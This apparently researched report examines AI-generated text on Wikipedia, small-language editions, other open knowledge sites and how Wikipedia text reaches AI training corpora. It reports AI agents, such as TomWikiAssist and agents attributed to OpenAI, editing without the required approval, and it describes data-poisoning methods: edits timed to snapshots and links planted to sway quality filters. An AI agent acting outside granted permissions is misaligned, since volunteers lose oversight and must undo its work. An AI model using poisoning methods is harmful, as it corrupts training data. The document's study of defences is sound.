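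Next she looks at the account's other contributions. An account that posts five articles of several thousand words within five minutes is suspicious even if the articles read well. The other edits also show how much text may need checking.

The slowest step is comparing the claims with their sources. In the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*, an AI-written passage cited real German and French publications, so checking only that they existed would have revealed nothing wrong. A volunteer had to read enough of them to see that they were off topic and that the French one was about a different organism.

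Editors repaired the beetle article but deleted another whose sources did not exist, according to Xataka On's *Wikipedia Is Filling Up So Much With AI-Generated Content*. The beetle is real, so an accurate article about it was still possible without the bad passage. When a reference does not exist, the project advises removing both the reference and the claim it was cited for. Volunteers can also cut an article to a few reliable sentences, or move it back to draft if it is less than 90 days old. If the subject does not merit an article, they can propose deletion.

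Checking every claim becomes impractical when one person has added AI-generated text to hundreds of pages. By June 2026, the English Wikipedia had adopted a guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content. Once a discussion has established that an editor has a history of AI use, volunteers may revert a series of that person's edits without reviewing each one. They may also propose deleting pages that nobody else has contributed much to, and an administrator can delete these after five days if nobody objects. The guideline applies to editors who are blocked or have made no more than five edits to articles in the past 30 days, and only to edits that match the timing and pattern of others that were very likely AI-generated. Anyone may restore the text, but they must first check all of it against its sources and take responsibility for it.

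### Why a detector score is not enough

| Evidence | What it can justify |
|---|---|
| Typical AI phrases, or a high detector score | A closer look at the text and its author's other edits |
| A source that does not support the claim | Removing or rewriting the claim |
| A chatbot's reply to its user left in a page | Speedy deletion |
| Nonexistent or implausible references, once editors have ruled out innocent causes | Speedy deletion |
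| A blocked or inactive editor's established history of AI use | Removing matching edits without checking each one |

Speedy deletion skips the discussion in which other editors might notice a mistake, so it needs evidence that an administrator can check directly. An administrator can see the words "Here is your Wikipedia article on" at the top of a page, but can't check what a detector's score of 98 percent is based on. 林承志 reports that even a very high score is not valid grounds for speedy deletion. A single faulty reference is not valid grounds either, because a typing error or a dead link can make a real source look invented.

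Even a perfect detector would not show whether someone had checked the text. It would also flag translations that the guideline allows.

If an administrator is considering a page for speedy deletion, its creator can object on the talk page. After deletion, the creator can ask the administrator to reconsider, or can request a formal review.

### Arguments over the ban

Human judges make mistakes too. WikiProject AI Cleanup cites research in which frequent users of language models recognised AI-written articles about 90 percent of the time, and concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably accused one editor wrongly. If she is right about 90 percent of both AI-written and human pages, that conclusion holds when half the pages she examines are AI-written. But if she examines 1,000 pages and 15 percent are AI-written, close to Pangram's estimate for new articles and drafts in early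 2026, she will tag 135 AI-written pages and 85 human ones, so nearly four in ten of her tags will be wrong. Volunteers usually start with pages that already look suspicious, which lowers that share.

The editor who called the policies extreme says that other editors wrongly accused them of adding AI-generated content to an article they had mostly written themselves. Their complaints to the Arbitration Committee and the Wikimedia Foundation failed. This is one person's account of a dispute that was still going on, but it shows how hard an accusation can be to overturn. Under the March guideline, editors need more than stylistic evidence to justify sanctions, and should consider whether the text meets the content policies. This protects people from blocks better than from suspicion. Authors who have kept their sources can at least show that those sources support what they wrote.

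Critics of AI-generated text worry about the work of checking it. If someone uses a chatbot to make 40 articles with ten references each, generating them might take an hour, while checking them at five minutes per reference takes more than 33 hours. Presumptive removal, which means deleting suspect text without checking it first, shifts that work to whoever wants to keep the text, but it also deletes some accurate passages that nobody has time to restore.

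Publishing the list of signs also helps people avoid them. Fast Company's *How to disguise your AI writing* (2025) recommended the list for that purpose, and a promoter can tell a chatbot to avoid every phrase on it. But keeping the list private would make it harder to train volunteers and to explain to newcomers why their text looked suspicious. Disguising the style also doesn't improve the sources. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing advises editors not to fix only the surface signs, because that can make text with deeper problems harder to find.

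A more basic disagreement is whether it matters who or what wrote a text if it is accurate. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* explains that Wiki Education initially held that using AI was not necessarily a problem if the text was accurate. After its staff checked the flagged articles, it told participants never to paste in a chatbot's output. Some editors also value human authorship for its own sake. In *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, Adair (2026) quotes the editor Barkeep49 as saying that it is important to Wikipedians that humans write the content. Another editor, David Lovett, liked the new guideline but thought it wasn't strict enough.

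The case for a general ban on AI-generated text is that reviewers can't tell whether an editor checked a generated paragraph line by line or not at all without repeating the work. Accuracy alone is a poor reason to remove a paragraph that was checked that thoroughly. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract under which editors put enough effort into their contributions that others don't have to clean up after them. The case for a ban would be weaker if software could check sources easily and reliably.

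### Checking claims and marking text

A member of WikiProject AI Cleanup has built a program that uses a language model to judge whether each reference on a page supports the claim it is cited for. It makes mistakes, but Le Fil IA reports that it is useful for finding obvious cases in bulk. It could give volunteers a list of footnotes to open first. Its more harmful mistake is to mark an unsupported claim as supported, because a volunteer may then never open the source.

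Crude citation errors take even less effort to find. In March 2026 The Signpost published an editor's account of searching Wikipedia for the titles of the papers numbered 1 to 1,000 in PubMed, a database of medical research. The editor then asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to exclude articles where the paper could plausibly be relevant, which left hundreds of articles. This method finds only citations to irrelevant papers, so it would miss an article that misdescribes a relevant one.

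The Wikimedia Foundation's Paste Check is meant to catch chatbot text before people publish it. It became a default feature of English Wikipedia on 24 September 2026, according to 林承志. When someone pastes a long enough passage into the visual editor, the software looks for attached information that identifies certain chatbots as the source. If it finds any, the writer can remove the passage or keep it and give a reason. Text without that information gets no prompt, and the software does not check whether the sources support the passage.

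A watermark in the wording would stay with the text when it is copied. OpenAI reportedly began watermarking text in the European Union in October 2026. In one well-known design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Human writing should use favoured words about half the time. If 130 of 200 words are favoured, fewer than one human text in 50,000 would match that by chance. If someone then replaces half of the words, the expected number falls to about 115, which about one human text in 50 would reach.

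A detector for such a mark could therefore have a known and very low false-positive rate on long, unaltered passages. But Wikipedia's volunteers would need access to the detector, and text from other companies' models would carry no mark unless those companies added their own. Permitted AI translations would also carry the mark, so editors would still have to check the content.

Some chatbots may also discourage people from breaking the rules. Claude sometimes refuses to write a Wikipedia article and cites the encyclopedia's policies, according to Le Fil IA. That could stop a well-meaning newcomer, but a determined promoter could switch to an open-weight model, which users can modify.

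### Agents that edit by themselves

An AI agent can find a subject, write an article and publish it without a person pasting in the text. Wikipedia has allowed automated editing since 2002, but an operator must get approval and supervise the program, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*.

In the first week of March 2026, an agent using the account TomWikiAssist began creating articles without that approval, including one on Constitutional AI, a method for training language models. Its operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). After Wikipedia's editors blocked the agent, it published blog posts criticising them. One post, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, stated that the edits "cited verifiable sources".

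The posts may have been less spontaneous than they seemed, since Jacobs said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*. He also called the ban an overreaction. But even if its sources were verifiable, the agent had skipped the approval process, and volunteers would still have had to check whether the sources supported the text. Lebleu, who proposed the March guideline, told Adair that an agent can run 24 hours a day and cause disruption on a much larger scale than a person can, even one using a chatbot.

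TomWikiAssist at least had one account, so volunteers could review its edits together. On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found unapproved edits on its sites by agents it believes OpenAI operated. Almost all were tests in "sandbox" practice areas, and none were on pages that general readers see, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). The Foundation considered a few edits potentially malicious but found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. Greig reported that OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment.

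These edits therefore aren't evidence that OpenAI's agents corrupted articles. The Foundation was more concerned about what could have happened and how much effort it took to trace the activity. It warned that agents could make misleading edits at scale, which volunteers would have to find and undo. It asked AI companies to make their systems easy for nonprofit sites to identify, so the sites can choose how to deal with them.

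Jimmy Wales told AFP that agents which don't edit could alert editors to specialised news they would otherwise miss, according to Kitson. An editor would then decide whether the news belonged in an article and write the text.

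## Smaller-language Wikipedias and other open knowledge sites

The checks described so far depend on the English edition's many volunteers. Wikipedia has 348 active language editions, and most apply broadly similar rules with far fewer people.

### Articles per editor

The table gives figures for early December 2026. An active user is an account that has done something on the site in the past 30 days. This measure is looser than five edits a month, but it allows comparison between editions.

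| Edition | Articles | Active users | Articles per active user |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,274,229 | 252,465 | 29 |
| Croatian | 237,139 | 1,061 | 224 |
| Scots | 34,029 | 125 | 272 |
| Vietnamese | 1,306,718 | 4,031 | 324 |
| Tumbuka | 20,313 | 31 | 655 |
| Serbo-Croatian | 462,074 | 281 | 1,644 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1,634,313 | 319 | 5,123 |
| Cebuano (Philippines) | 6,116,383 | 203 | 30,130 |

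If active users split the work of checking every article once a year equally, each would have to read one article every 12 or 13 days on the English edition and about 83 a day on the Cebuano edition. The promoters of David Woodard benefited from the shortage of editors on smaller editions.

Programs that write articles produce the most extreme ratios. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025) cites earlier work that found programs had generated more than half of the articles in the Vietnamese and Serbo-Croatian editions. On the Egyptian Arabic edition, one user generated over a million articles of disputed quality, equal to about three-fifths of the edition's present size. Programs created nearly all Cebuano articles, chiefly Lsjbot, which Sverker Johansson developed for the Swedish edition.

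Lsjbot generates articles without a language model, by putting values from a database of species or places into ready-made sentences. The record for a river becomes a short article with the river's name, country and position. Such a program can't add praise of its own, and its operator can correct a badly worded template in every article at once. But it also copies any mistake in the database into an article. Researchers who examined template-generated articles in the Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic editions found little prose and few or no citations.

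The English edition also used this method early on. According to Reeves and Simperl, Wikipedia's first bot generated articles from US census results. The difference is that the English edition then attracted enough people to expand and correct many of them.

### Scots

Scots, a language closely related to English, has had a Wikipedia since 2005. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote nearly 23,000 of its articles, at least a third of the edition. A Reddit user drew attention to the teenager's work in August 2020. Many of the articles were essentially English with Scots words and spellings substituted. Robert McColl Millar, a professor of linguistics and Scottish language at the University of Aberdeen, said they showed "a very limited knowledge" of modern Scots and its earlier forms.

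The teenager had meant well, and apologised. The usual content rules would not have caught the problem, because an article can be accurate, well sourced and neutral and still be in bad Scots. Only someone who knows the language can see that, and few such people were checking. Years earlier, in 2014, a writer for Slate had compared the site's prose to a transcription of someone speaking English with a Scottish accent, and mentioned a Wikipedia editor who had proposed closing the edition because they thought it was a joke.

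The publicity in 2020 brought the edition the readers it had lacked. Scots speakers and editors from other Wikipedias reviewed the articles and deleted most of the teenager's work. The edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021, and has since lost another 6,000.

### Croatian

From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of the administrators who enforced Croatian Wikipedia's rules introduced far-right bias and disinformation. They banned and blocked people who disagreed and ran fake accounts to make their policies look popular, according to a University of Washington summary quoted in The Signpost. Smallbones (2021), in *Croatian Wikipedia*, identifies the group's leader as Kubura, whom volunteers from across Wikimedia's projects banned from every project in November 2020. One participant in the ban discussion said Kubura had an "army of socks" (fake accounts).

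Administrators could do this with their ordinary powers. A blocked editor cannot revert a biased sentence, vote to remove an administrator, or point out that five supporters in a debate may be one person. Each block therefore made the next vote easier to win. The revision history stayed public, but few outsiders could read Croatian, and Wikipedia's editions normally govern themselves.

*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares the Croatian edition with the Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions, which avoided capture although their languages are very similar. A shortage of editors can't be the whole explanation, since the Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions each have fewer than 300 active users today, about a quarter of the Croatian number. The paper suggests that the Croatian edition was a more valuable target, that its early leadership was less open to new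 people, and that it relied more on personal relationships than on formal procedures. These explanations fit all four cases, which are too few to test them.

A report that the Wikimedia Foundation commissioned in 2021 also put some of the blame on having separate editions for national variants of what is arguably one language. A shared edition would have exposed the nationalists to more editors who disagreed with them.

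In 2026 the Foundation banned a group of Serbian Wikipedia editors from all Wikimedia sites, a measure its policy describes as a last resort. The Signpost found that the group included government supporters, government opponents and people whose editing was fairly apolitical, although most outside media interpreted this as a ban on ultranationalists.

### Greenlandic

The Greenlandic edition had almost no community. About 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed over two decades, according to the decision reposted in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. One reason may be that educated Greenlanders do much of their writing in other languages. Eurac Research's *Greenland* notes that many study in Denmark, where Danish and English dominate academic life.

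*How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Pam, 2025) reposts the opening of an MIT Technology Review article about Kenneth Wehr, a German who moved to Copenhagen to study Greenlandic. When he began managing the Greenlandic Wikipedia around 2021, he deleted almost everything in it because he thought it could not survive otherwise. According to the magazine, one article had given Canada's population as 41.

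People kept adding machine-generated text after the old articles were deleted. They had first used experimental Greenlandic translation programs and later tools such as Google Translate, which often produced nonsense. Wehr was the only active administrator, so he had to find and delete this text.

On 12 September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee, which decides which editions open and close, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. It cited the lack of a community, the risk of harm to the language, and an apparently negative attitude towards the project in Greenland. The edition closed two weeks later, on the same day as the Cree edition, which was written in an Indigenous language of Canada. Any remaining content was to go to the Wikimedia Incubator, where volunteers prepare new editions.

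Closing the Greenlandic Wikipedia removes one of the few places online where anyone can publish in the language, and future volunteers will have to start again in the Incubator. But its editors were mainly people who didn't know Greenlandic. The Scots edition had a better case for staying open because speakers came forward to repair it.

### Does bad text make translation worse?

Some linguists fear a loop in which people fill a small Wikipedia with poor machine translations, developers train new translation programs on those articles, and people then use the programs to write more articles. The evidence for this loop is uneven.

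Volunteers working on four African languages told MIT Technology Review that 40 to 60 percent of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained some uncorrected machine translation. These rough estimates suggest that the Greenlandic case was not unusual.

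Developers train models on Wikipedia. Huang and colleagues note that it was one of the five datasets behind GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Bad articles probably matter more in a small language, because there is less other text to outweigh them. Suppose a developer can find only 15,000 sentences in a language, 10,000 of them from Wikipedia. If 60 percent of the Wikipedia sentences are bad translations, then bad translations make up 40 percent of the training data.

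The evidence is weakest on whether badly run editions make the programs trained on them worse. Trond Trosterud, a computational linguist at the University of Tromsø, has said he finds it hard to imagine that such editions will have no consequences for AI models in those languages. That expectation is reasonable, but nobody seems to have published a direct test of it. Such a test would train one copy of a program on a small edition as it stands and another on a version that speakers had cleaned up, then ask speakers to grade the translations.

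Huang and colleagues tested a related danger, that machine-translated text could distort the benchmarks developers use to grade translation programs. They took a standard set of Wikipedia sentences with translations into many languages, and replaced the translations into 11 languages with ones by GPT-4o mini. They then scored several programs by how closely their output matched each set. Against the original French translations, a program from Helsinki scored 88.4 and one from Facebook 87.0. Against the replacements, Helsinki's scored 89.4 and Facebook's 96.8, which reversed their order. A developer could therefore mistake a resemblance to another machine's output for an improvement. However, all 11 languages are widely spoken, so the study provides little evidence of how large the effect would be in Greenlandic.

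The last part of the loop is also only partly documented. The Greenlandic edition received text from successive generations of translation programs, but it is unclear whether the later programs were trained on articles that the earlier ones produced. If they were, this would be a small case of model collapse, the loss of quality when models are trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

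### Wikidata

Wikidata stores facts as short, structured claims. An item about the water-filter firm might give its founding year and headquarters, each with a reference, but Wikidata has no obvious field for "the region's leading maker". Software can also flag impossible values, such as a date of death earlier than the date of birth.

Researchers compiled about 24 million human edits made to Wikidata by late 2014 and found that editors had rolled back roughly 100,000 of them, or 0.4 percent, as vandalism. That count excludes vandalism nobody noticed. Some automated edits are also hard to detect. Reeves and Simperl describe a study that looked for edits recorded as human but probably made by bots, using clues such as how often an account edited and how much its comments varied.

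Wikidata's policy is that most claims should have a reference, but the software accepts claims without one. Many references only cite a Wikipedia edition, so an error can spread from a small edition to Wikidata and then to other sites. A subject also needs less coverage for a Wikidata item than for a Wikipedia article. It can qualify for an item if it is clearly identifiable and serious public sources describe it, so the soil-sensor start-up might get an item even though it can't get an article.

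### Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, readers vote answers up or down, and a programmer can often test an answer by running the code. On 5 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release, the site banned answers written with it because they were easy to produce and looked plausible but were too often wrong. The policy now covers other generative AI.

Researchers at Purdue University later checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 of the site's questions and found incorrect information in 52 percent. Today's models write far better code, so that figure is out of date. The researchers also had 12 people compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The participants overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time, partly because the answers were thorough and well written. That finding may have held up better. Voting does little to filter out wrong answers if voters judge an answer by its style and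 don't run the code.

The ban was also hard to enforce. In May 2023 the company that owns the site told its volunteer moderators to stop removing most suspected AI answers, because it believed they were wrongly accusing too many people. Many moderators went on strike in June. The strike ended in August, after the two sides negotiated what evidence would justify a removal.

Meanwhile, fewer and fewer people were available to vote. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity had fallen by about a quarter relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT.

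### OpenStreetMap

OpenStreetMap is a world map that volunteers draw and edit. They settle most disputes by what exists on the ground, which a local person can check in person. A comparison published in 2010 found that OpenStreetMap's London roads were on average about six metres from where Britain's national mapping agency placed them.

Reverting an edit on OpenStreetMap doesn't automatically correct copies of the data. In August 2018, a vandal gave New York City an antisemitic name on the map. Volunteers undid the change within about two hours, but Mapbox, a company that supplies maps to other businesses, had already imported the bad data. Almost three weeks later, the name appeared in Snapchat and other apps.

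The project asks companies and other organised groups to disclose their mapping, much as Wikipedia asks paid editors to disclose their work. Anyone planning automated edits is supposed to discuss them with the community first. A study that Reeves and Simperl cite found that automation is more disputed on the project than on Wikipedia. Checking the map on the ground requires somebody who lives nearby, so a remote district, like a small Wikipedia, can have too few people to check edits.

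### arXiv

arXiv is a free archive where scientists post papers, usually before peer review. New authors generally need an endorsement from an established author in their field, and moderators look at each paper before it appears. They consider whether it is on topic and of scholarly interest, but they don't verify its results.

That allowed a serious failure. In late 2024 an MIT doctoral student in economics posted a paper on arXiv reporting that an AI tool had greatly increased materials scientists' discoveries. Newspapers covered it and prominent economists praised it. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper.

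Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only if a journal or conference has already accepted them after peer review. Language models had made review articles quick to write, and the section was receiving hundreds a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies. In January 2026, arXiv also stopped exempting new authors from needing a personal endorsement on the basis of an institutional email address alone. These limits save moderators work, but they delay good surveys and make it harder for researchers without connections to submit.

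### Conditions that help

The number of capable readers per page seems to matter more than a site's size. The Wikipedia in Nawat, an Indigenous language of El Salvador, has only 266 articles, but it also has 16 active users. That is about 17 articles per active user, a better ratio than the English edition's. It spent 16 years in the Incubator, much of that time dormant, until a group revived it by mobilising the community and training people, according to Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026). It became an official edition in January 2026. If it now grows only as fast as its readership, it should stay easier to check than an edition that a program filled in a few months.

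How easily a claim can be tested depends on the claim as well as the site. A local mapper could confirm in an afternoon that the water-filter firm has a second factory, but neither a visit nor a computer program could show whether the firm is "widely regarded" as the leading maker. Promoters therefore have good reason to prefer claims that are hard to test.

A lasting public edit history helps most with repairs. Once somebody had raised the alarm about the Scots edition, reviewers could use the history to list every article the teenager had written. An outside expert used the same kind of record to reconstruct what had happened on the Croatian edition, but only after nobody with the power to intervene had acted on it for about a decade.

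Barriers to entry reduce the number of bad contributions, and arXiv and the Incubator both rely on them. They also give power to whoever controls admission. The Croatian administrators made their edition very hard to join for anyone who disagreed with them, so these barriers are safest where outsiders can overrule the people who control admission.

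## How Wikipedia text enters training corpora, and what builders can check

AI developers can get Wikipedia's text in bulk from a database dump, a paid feed or a web crawl. A dump is a free file containing every article in a language edition as it stood when the Wikimedia Foundation copied it. The paid feed, Wikimedia Enterprise, serves companies that use a lot of Wikimedia's content. Its first customers, in 2022, were Google and the Internet Archive, according to Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI*. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) explains that the feed packages public data in a more convenient form, and that the Foundation created it because crawlers were placing an enormous load on its servers.

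A web crawl can bring in Wikipedia's text even if a corpus builder never chose to include it, because many other sites copy its articles. *OPEN-1B* (2026), for example, describes a training mixture that is about 80 percent web data and has no separate Wikipedia source.

### What gets lost on the way

In a dump, the article about the water-filter firm is in wikitext, Wikipedia's markup language. Wikitext codes produce the links, footnotes and warning banners that readers see, and builders remove the codes to get plain prose. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes using a program called WikiExtractor for this. The builders ran it on the March 2023 versions of the English and Simple English editions, then dropped any document of 25 words or fewer.

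Such programs normally discard footnotes and banners along with the codes. The founder's sentence then enters the corpus without the footnote citing a trade magazine that didn't support it. If an editor had added "citation needed" after the sentence, or a notice about advertising at the top of the article, the program would probably have discarded that too. The revision history and talk pages are in separate files, which a builder who wants only articles has no reason to download. The corpus therefore doesn't show which sentences editors have disputed.

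Builders then filter the text, mainly the crawled pages. Olmo 3's builders removed 84.6 percent of their initial 252.6 billion web documents with simple rules about length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases and language. None of these rules tests whether a statement is true, and a calm, grammatical article about a filter company would pass them all.

Builders also remove duplicates, which can affect whether a corrected article stays in the corpus. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, treats two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90 percent of their 20-grams, or runs of 20 consecutive words. A 500-word article has 481 such runs, and only 32 of them would contain any part of the founder's 13-word sentence. The versions with and without her sentence would therefore count as duplicates, and only one would stay.

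Olmo 3's builders kept the most recently crawled page from each group of near-duplicates. This should usually favour corrected text, but it can keep an uncorrected copy if a crawler visits the corrected Wikipedia article in May and then, in June, visits a site that copied the article before the correction.

Some builders also use text that a language model has rewritten. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the sources for a model called Soofi S. About 30 percent of the text assembled for its main training stage was web text that a model had reworded, translated or turned into questions and answers. This process could turn the founder's boast into a question about who makes the region's best-known filters, with her firm as the answer. A builder who searched the corpus for her exact words would not find the claim.

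### How much of the training text is Wikipedia

Builders decide how often a model trains on each source. They may repeat a small source several times or use only part of it. They measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

Older models relied heavily on Wikipedia. It supplied over 75 percent of the words for BERT, a Google model from 2018, according to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. The newer examples below include *Manacá-1B* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese model, and the small research models in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026). The Common Pile row is for Comma, a model its builders trained to test the corpus.

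| Model | Wikipedia's share of the training text | Passes over that text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3% | 3.4 |
| LLaMA, 2023 | 4.5% | about 2.5 |
| Comma, 2025 | 8.6%, including sister sites | 6, or 12 in a longer run |
| Olmo 3, 2025 | 0.04%, including Wikibooks | less than 1 |
| Research models in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, 2026 | 6% | at most 1 |
| Manacá-1B, 2026 | 3%, in Portuguese | about 2 |
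| Soofi S, 2026 | 0.2%, then 0.3% in a final stage, in English | 5, then 2 |

Wikipedia's share is tiny in some recent models because the rest of the corpus has grown so much. Soofi S trained on about 27 trillion tokens, and the English Wikipedia supplied about 10 billion of them before repetition. Even with a small share, a model can train on the same Wikipedia sentence several times. Soofi S probably trained on the founder's sentence six or seven times if it was in the copy its builders used, whereas Olmo 3 used only about two-thirds of its Wikipedia text, which may not have included the sentence. The table leaves out copies of Wikipedia collected by web crawls.

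Builders sometimes repeat a source in the training data because of its reputation. The Common Pile's builders tested each of their larger sources by training a model on it, but they assumed the smaller ones were high quality and repeated them six times. Wikimedia Enterprise encourages model makers to repeat Wikipedia, though it has a commercial interest in this.

Some models have used nothing else for smaller languages. The multilingual version of BERT trained entirely on Wikipedia, in 104 languages.

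### Wikipedia as the standard for other sites

Wikipedia can also affect which other websites enter a corpus, because some builders have used it to choose among crawled web pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to favour pages that resembled a set of trusted texts, including Wikipedia. For LLaMA, Meta trained one to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites from random pages, and discarded those that did not resemble cited pages.

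Under Meta's method, a promoter who plants a link in a Wikipedia footnote can add the linked page to the classifier's examples of quality. One link would have almost no effect, because the classifier learns what many cited pages have in common. It then scores each page on its text, whether or not Wikipedia links to it. Thousands of links to similar sites could matter more. If a builder used this method for French, the 2,187 largely AI-generated news sites that Next found among Wikipedia's references could train the classifier to favour others like them.

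A single link matters more when a builder adds the cited pages to the corpus. The mixture in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* includes a source called "Wikiref", which supplies 7.4 percent of the tokens, more than Wikipedia does. The name suggests it consists of web pages cited on Wikipedia. In such a corpus, one accepted footnote could add a company's whole press release, most of which Wikipedia's editors would not have allowed into an article.

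Newer filters are often trained on other examples of good text. Olmo 3's builders took theirs from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply and from three collections made up largely of chatbot text. This removes the advantage of a planted link, but the filter may favour pages that read like a chatbot's answers, which a promoter can easily produce.

### Why subtle insertions fill a snapshot

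The number of bad insertions in a snapshot depends on how many arrive and how long they last. Suppose one arrives every day and each lasts 30 days. On any given day, the insertions from the past 30 days are still live, so there are 30 of them. In general, if the rates are steady:

number present = arrivals per day × mean survival in days

Now suppose that vandals make 1,000 crude edits a day, which last ten minutes on average, while promoters make 10 subtle edits a day, which last three years. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so a snapshot taken at a random moment would contain

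1,000 × 10 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 7 crude edits

10 × 1,095 = 10,950 subtle edits

Of the crude and subtle edits that arrive, only 1 percent are subtle, but subtle edits make up more than 99.9 percent of those in the snapshot. Halving the time crude edits survive, to five minutes, would keep three or four of them out of the snapshot, while halving it for subtle edits would keep out 5,475. Even when patrollers catch nearly all of these edits, the ones in a snapshot are therefore mostly those that patrolling misses.

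These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real rates for promotion. The formula also uses the mean survival time, which can be far from the median that studies tend to report. If 99 insertions out of 100 last an hour and the other lasts three years, the median is one hour but the mean is 11 days.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

The calculation assumes that editors don't know when the copy will be made, but a vandal who knew could get even a crude edit into it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could have estimated when Wikimedia's software would reach a particular page, because it copied articles on a published schedule and in a predictable order.

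Carlini and colleagues estimated that such an attack could have put malicious edits into 6.5 percent of English articles in a snapshot. Across the 35 other language editions they studied, the median was 8.2 percent and the highest was 25.3 percent. Of these editions, 22 were more vulnerable than the English edition, mainly because smaller editions are quicker to copy and the timing is easier to predict.

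Nobody is likely to reach those percentages in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast an account can edit and administrators would block an account that damaged thousands of articles. But an attacker who cares about one subject needs to alter only a few pages. The estimate is also based on only one attempt per article. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

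They proposed that Wikimedia copy the articles in random order over a longer period, which would make the timing hard to guess. They calculated that spreading the copying randomly over 24 hours would protect about 89.5 percent of articles, because volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold back each snapshot and apply any reverts that trusted editors made in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50 to 90 percent.

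Both fixes work less well on pages with little activity, and an attacker could restore an edit from another account. Neither fix does much about the founder's sentence, because she doesn't need to time it to the snapshot. In the example above, holding the snapshot for a day would remove the seven crude edits and perhaps 10 of the 10,950 subtle ones.

Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper appeared. It is unclear whether Wikimedia has since changed how it makes the dumps, but anyone can download a dump, wait a month and check which of its newest edits Wikipedia's editors have since reverted. Subscribers to the paid feed also get a score for how likely each edit is to be reverted, to help them decide whether to take the edit or wait for the next revision, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*.

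### Keeping only text that has lasted

A builder could go further and keep only sentences that have been in an article for some minimum time. A 30-day rule would remove all seven crude edits in the example but only 300 of the subtle edits. A one-year rule would remove 3,650 of the subtle edits and leave 7,300.

The longer rule would also exclude a year of news, new articles, updated figures and corrections. If an editor replaced a wrong date last week, going back to last year's wording would restore the error, so it is safer for a builder to leave out the whole sentence until the new version is old enough.

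Age is also weak evidence that a sentence is accurate when few people read the page. The American teenager's Scots articles would have passed almost any age test, because few speakers looked at them for years. A builder could require a sentence to survive a certain number of page views instead of days, but this would remove most of a small edition, including the good articles. For a language with little other text, losing those articles may be worse than keeping some errors.

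### Using what editors did later

Editors keep working on Wikipedia after a snapshot, and builders can apply some of that work to an old copy. The easiest check is to compare the snapshot with a current list of articles and drop those that editors have deleted. With a copy from early 2025, this would remove the 315 articles about David Woodard that volunteers deleted that year. Builders would need to identify articles that had only moved to a new title, so as not to drop them. The check would also remove some accurate articles, because editors delete many pages for lack of notability rather than for errors.

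Warning banners and tags are useful if the builder reads them before removing the markup. Dropping every tagged article would be wasteful. The roughly 604,000 pages tagged "citation needed" in 2025 would be over 8 percent of the English edition if all of them were English articles. Dropping only the tagged sentences would remove far less text. But tags mark only the problems somebody noticed, so heavily read pages may have more tags than neglected pages that are worse.

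Removing text by banned accounts takes more work. The builder has to process the full revision history to find who added each surviving sentence, and later editors may have reworded those sentences. Removing everything the accounts wrote would also delete the harmless edits that covert editors make as cover. Removing only their edits on the subjects they were promoting would be more precise, but someone would have to identify those subjects. Bans can still come early enough to help, as they did for the 26 accounts in the Portland case, but this method can't find text by accounts that nobody has caught.

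Builders also have to keep updating a corpus to benefit from clean-ups. Olmo 3 came out in late 2025 with a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, which its builders had taken from an earlier corpus. OPEN-1B's builders rely on others' filtering and do not repeat it, so they would get a correction to one of their sources only by downloading a new version. Updating takes computing time. It also makes research harder to repeat, since two teams can compare their methods fairly only if they train on the same text.

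Good records make a corpus easier to update. Manacá-1B's builders store each portion of cleaned text with its source, language and a quality score, which would let them replace the Portuguese Wikipedia text without rebuilding the rest of the corpus.

### Avoiding AI-generated text

IBTimes UK presents English Wikipedia's ban on AI writing as a way to protect a "purely human-written corpus". Many builders would like such a corpus, and they can try to get one by running an AI detector on the articles or by using a copy of Wikipedia from before chatbots became common.

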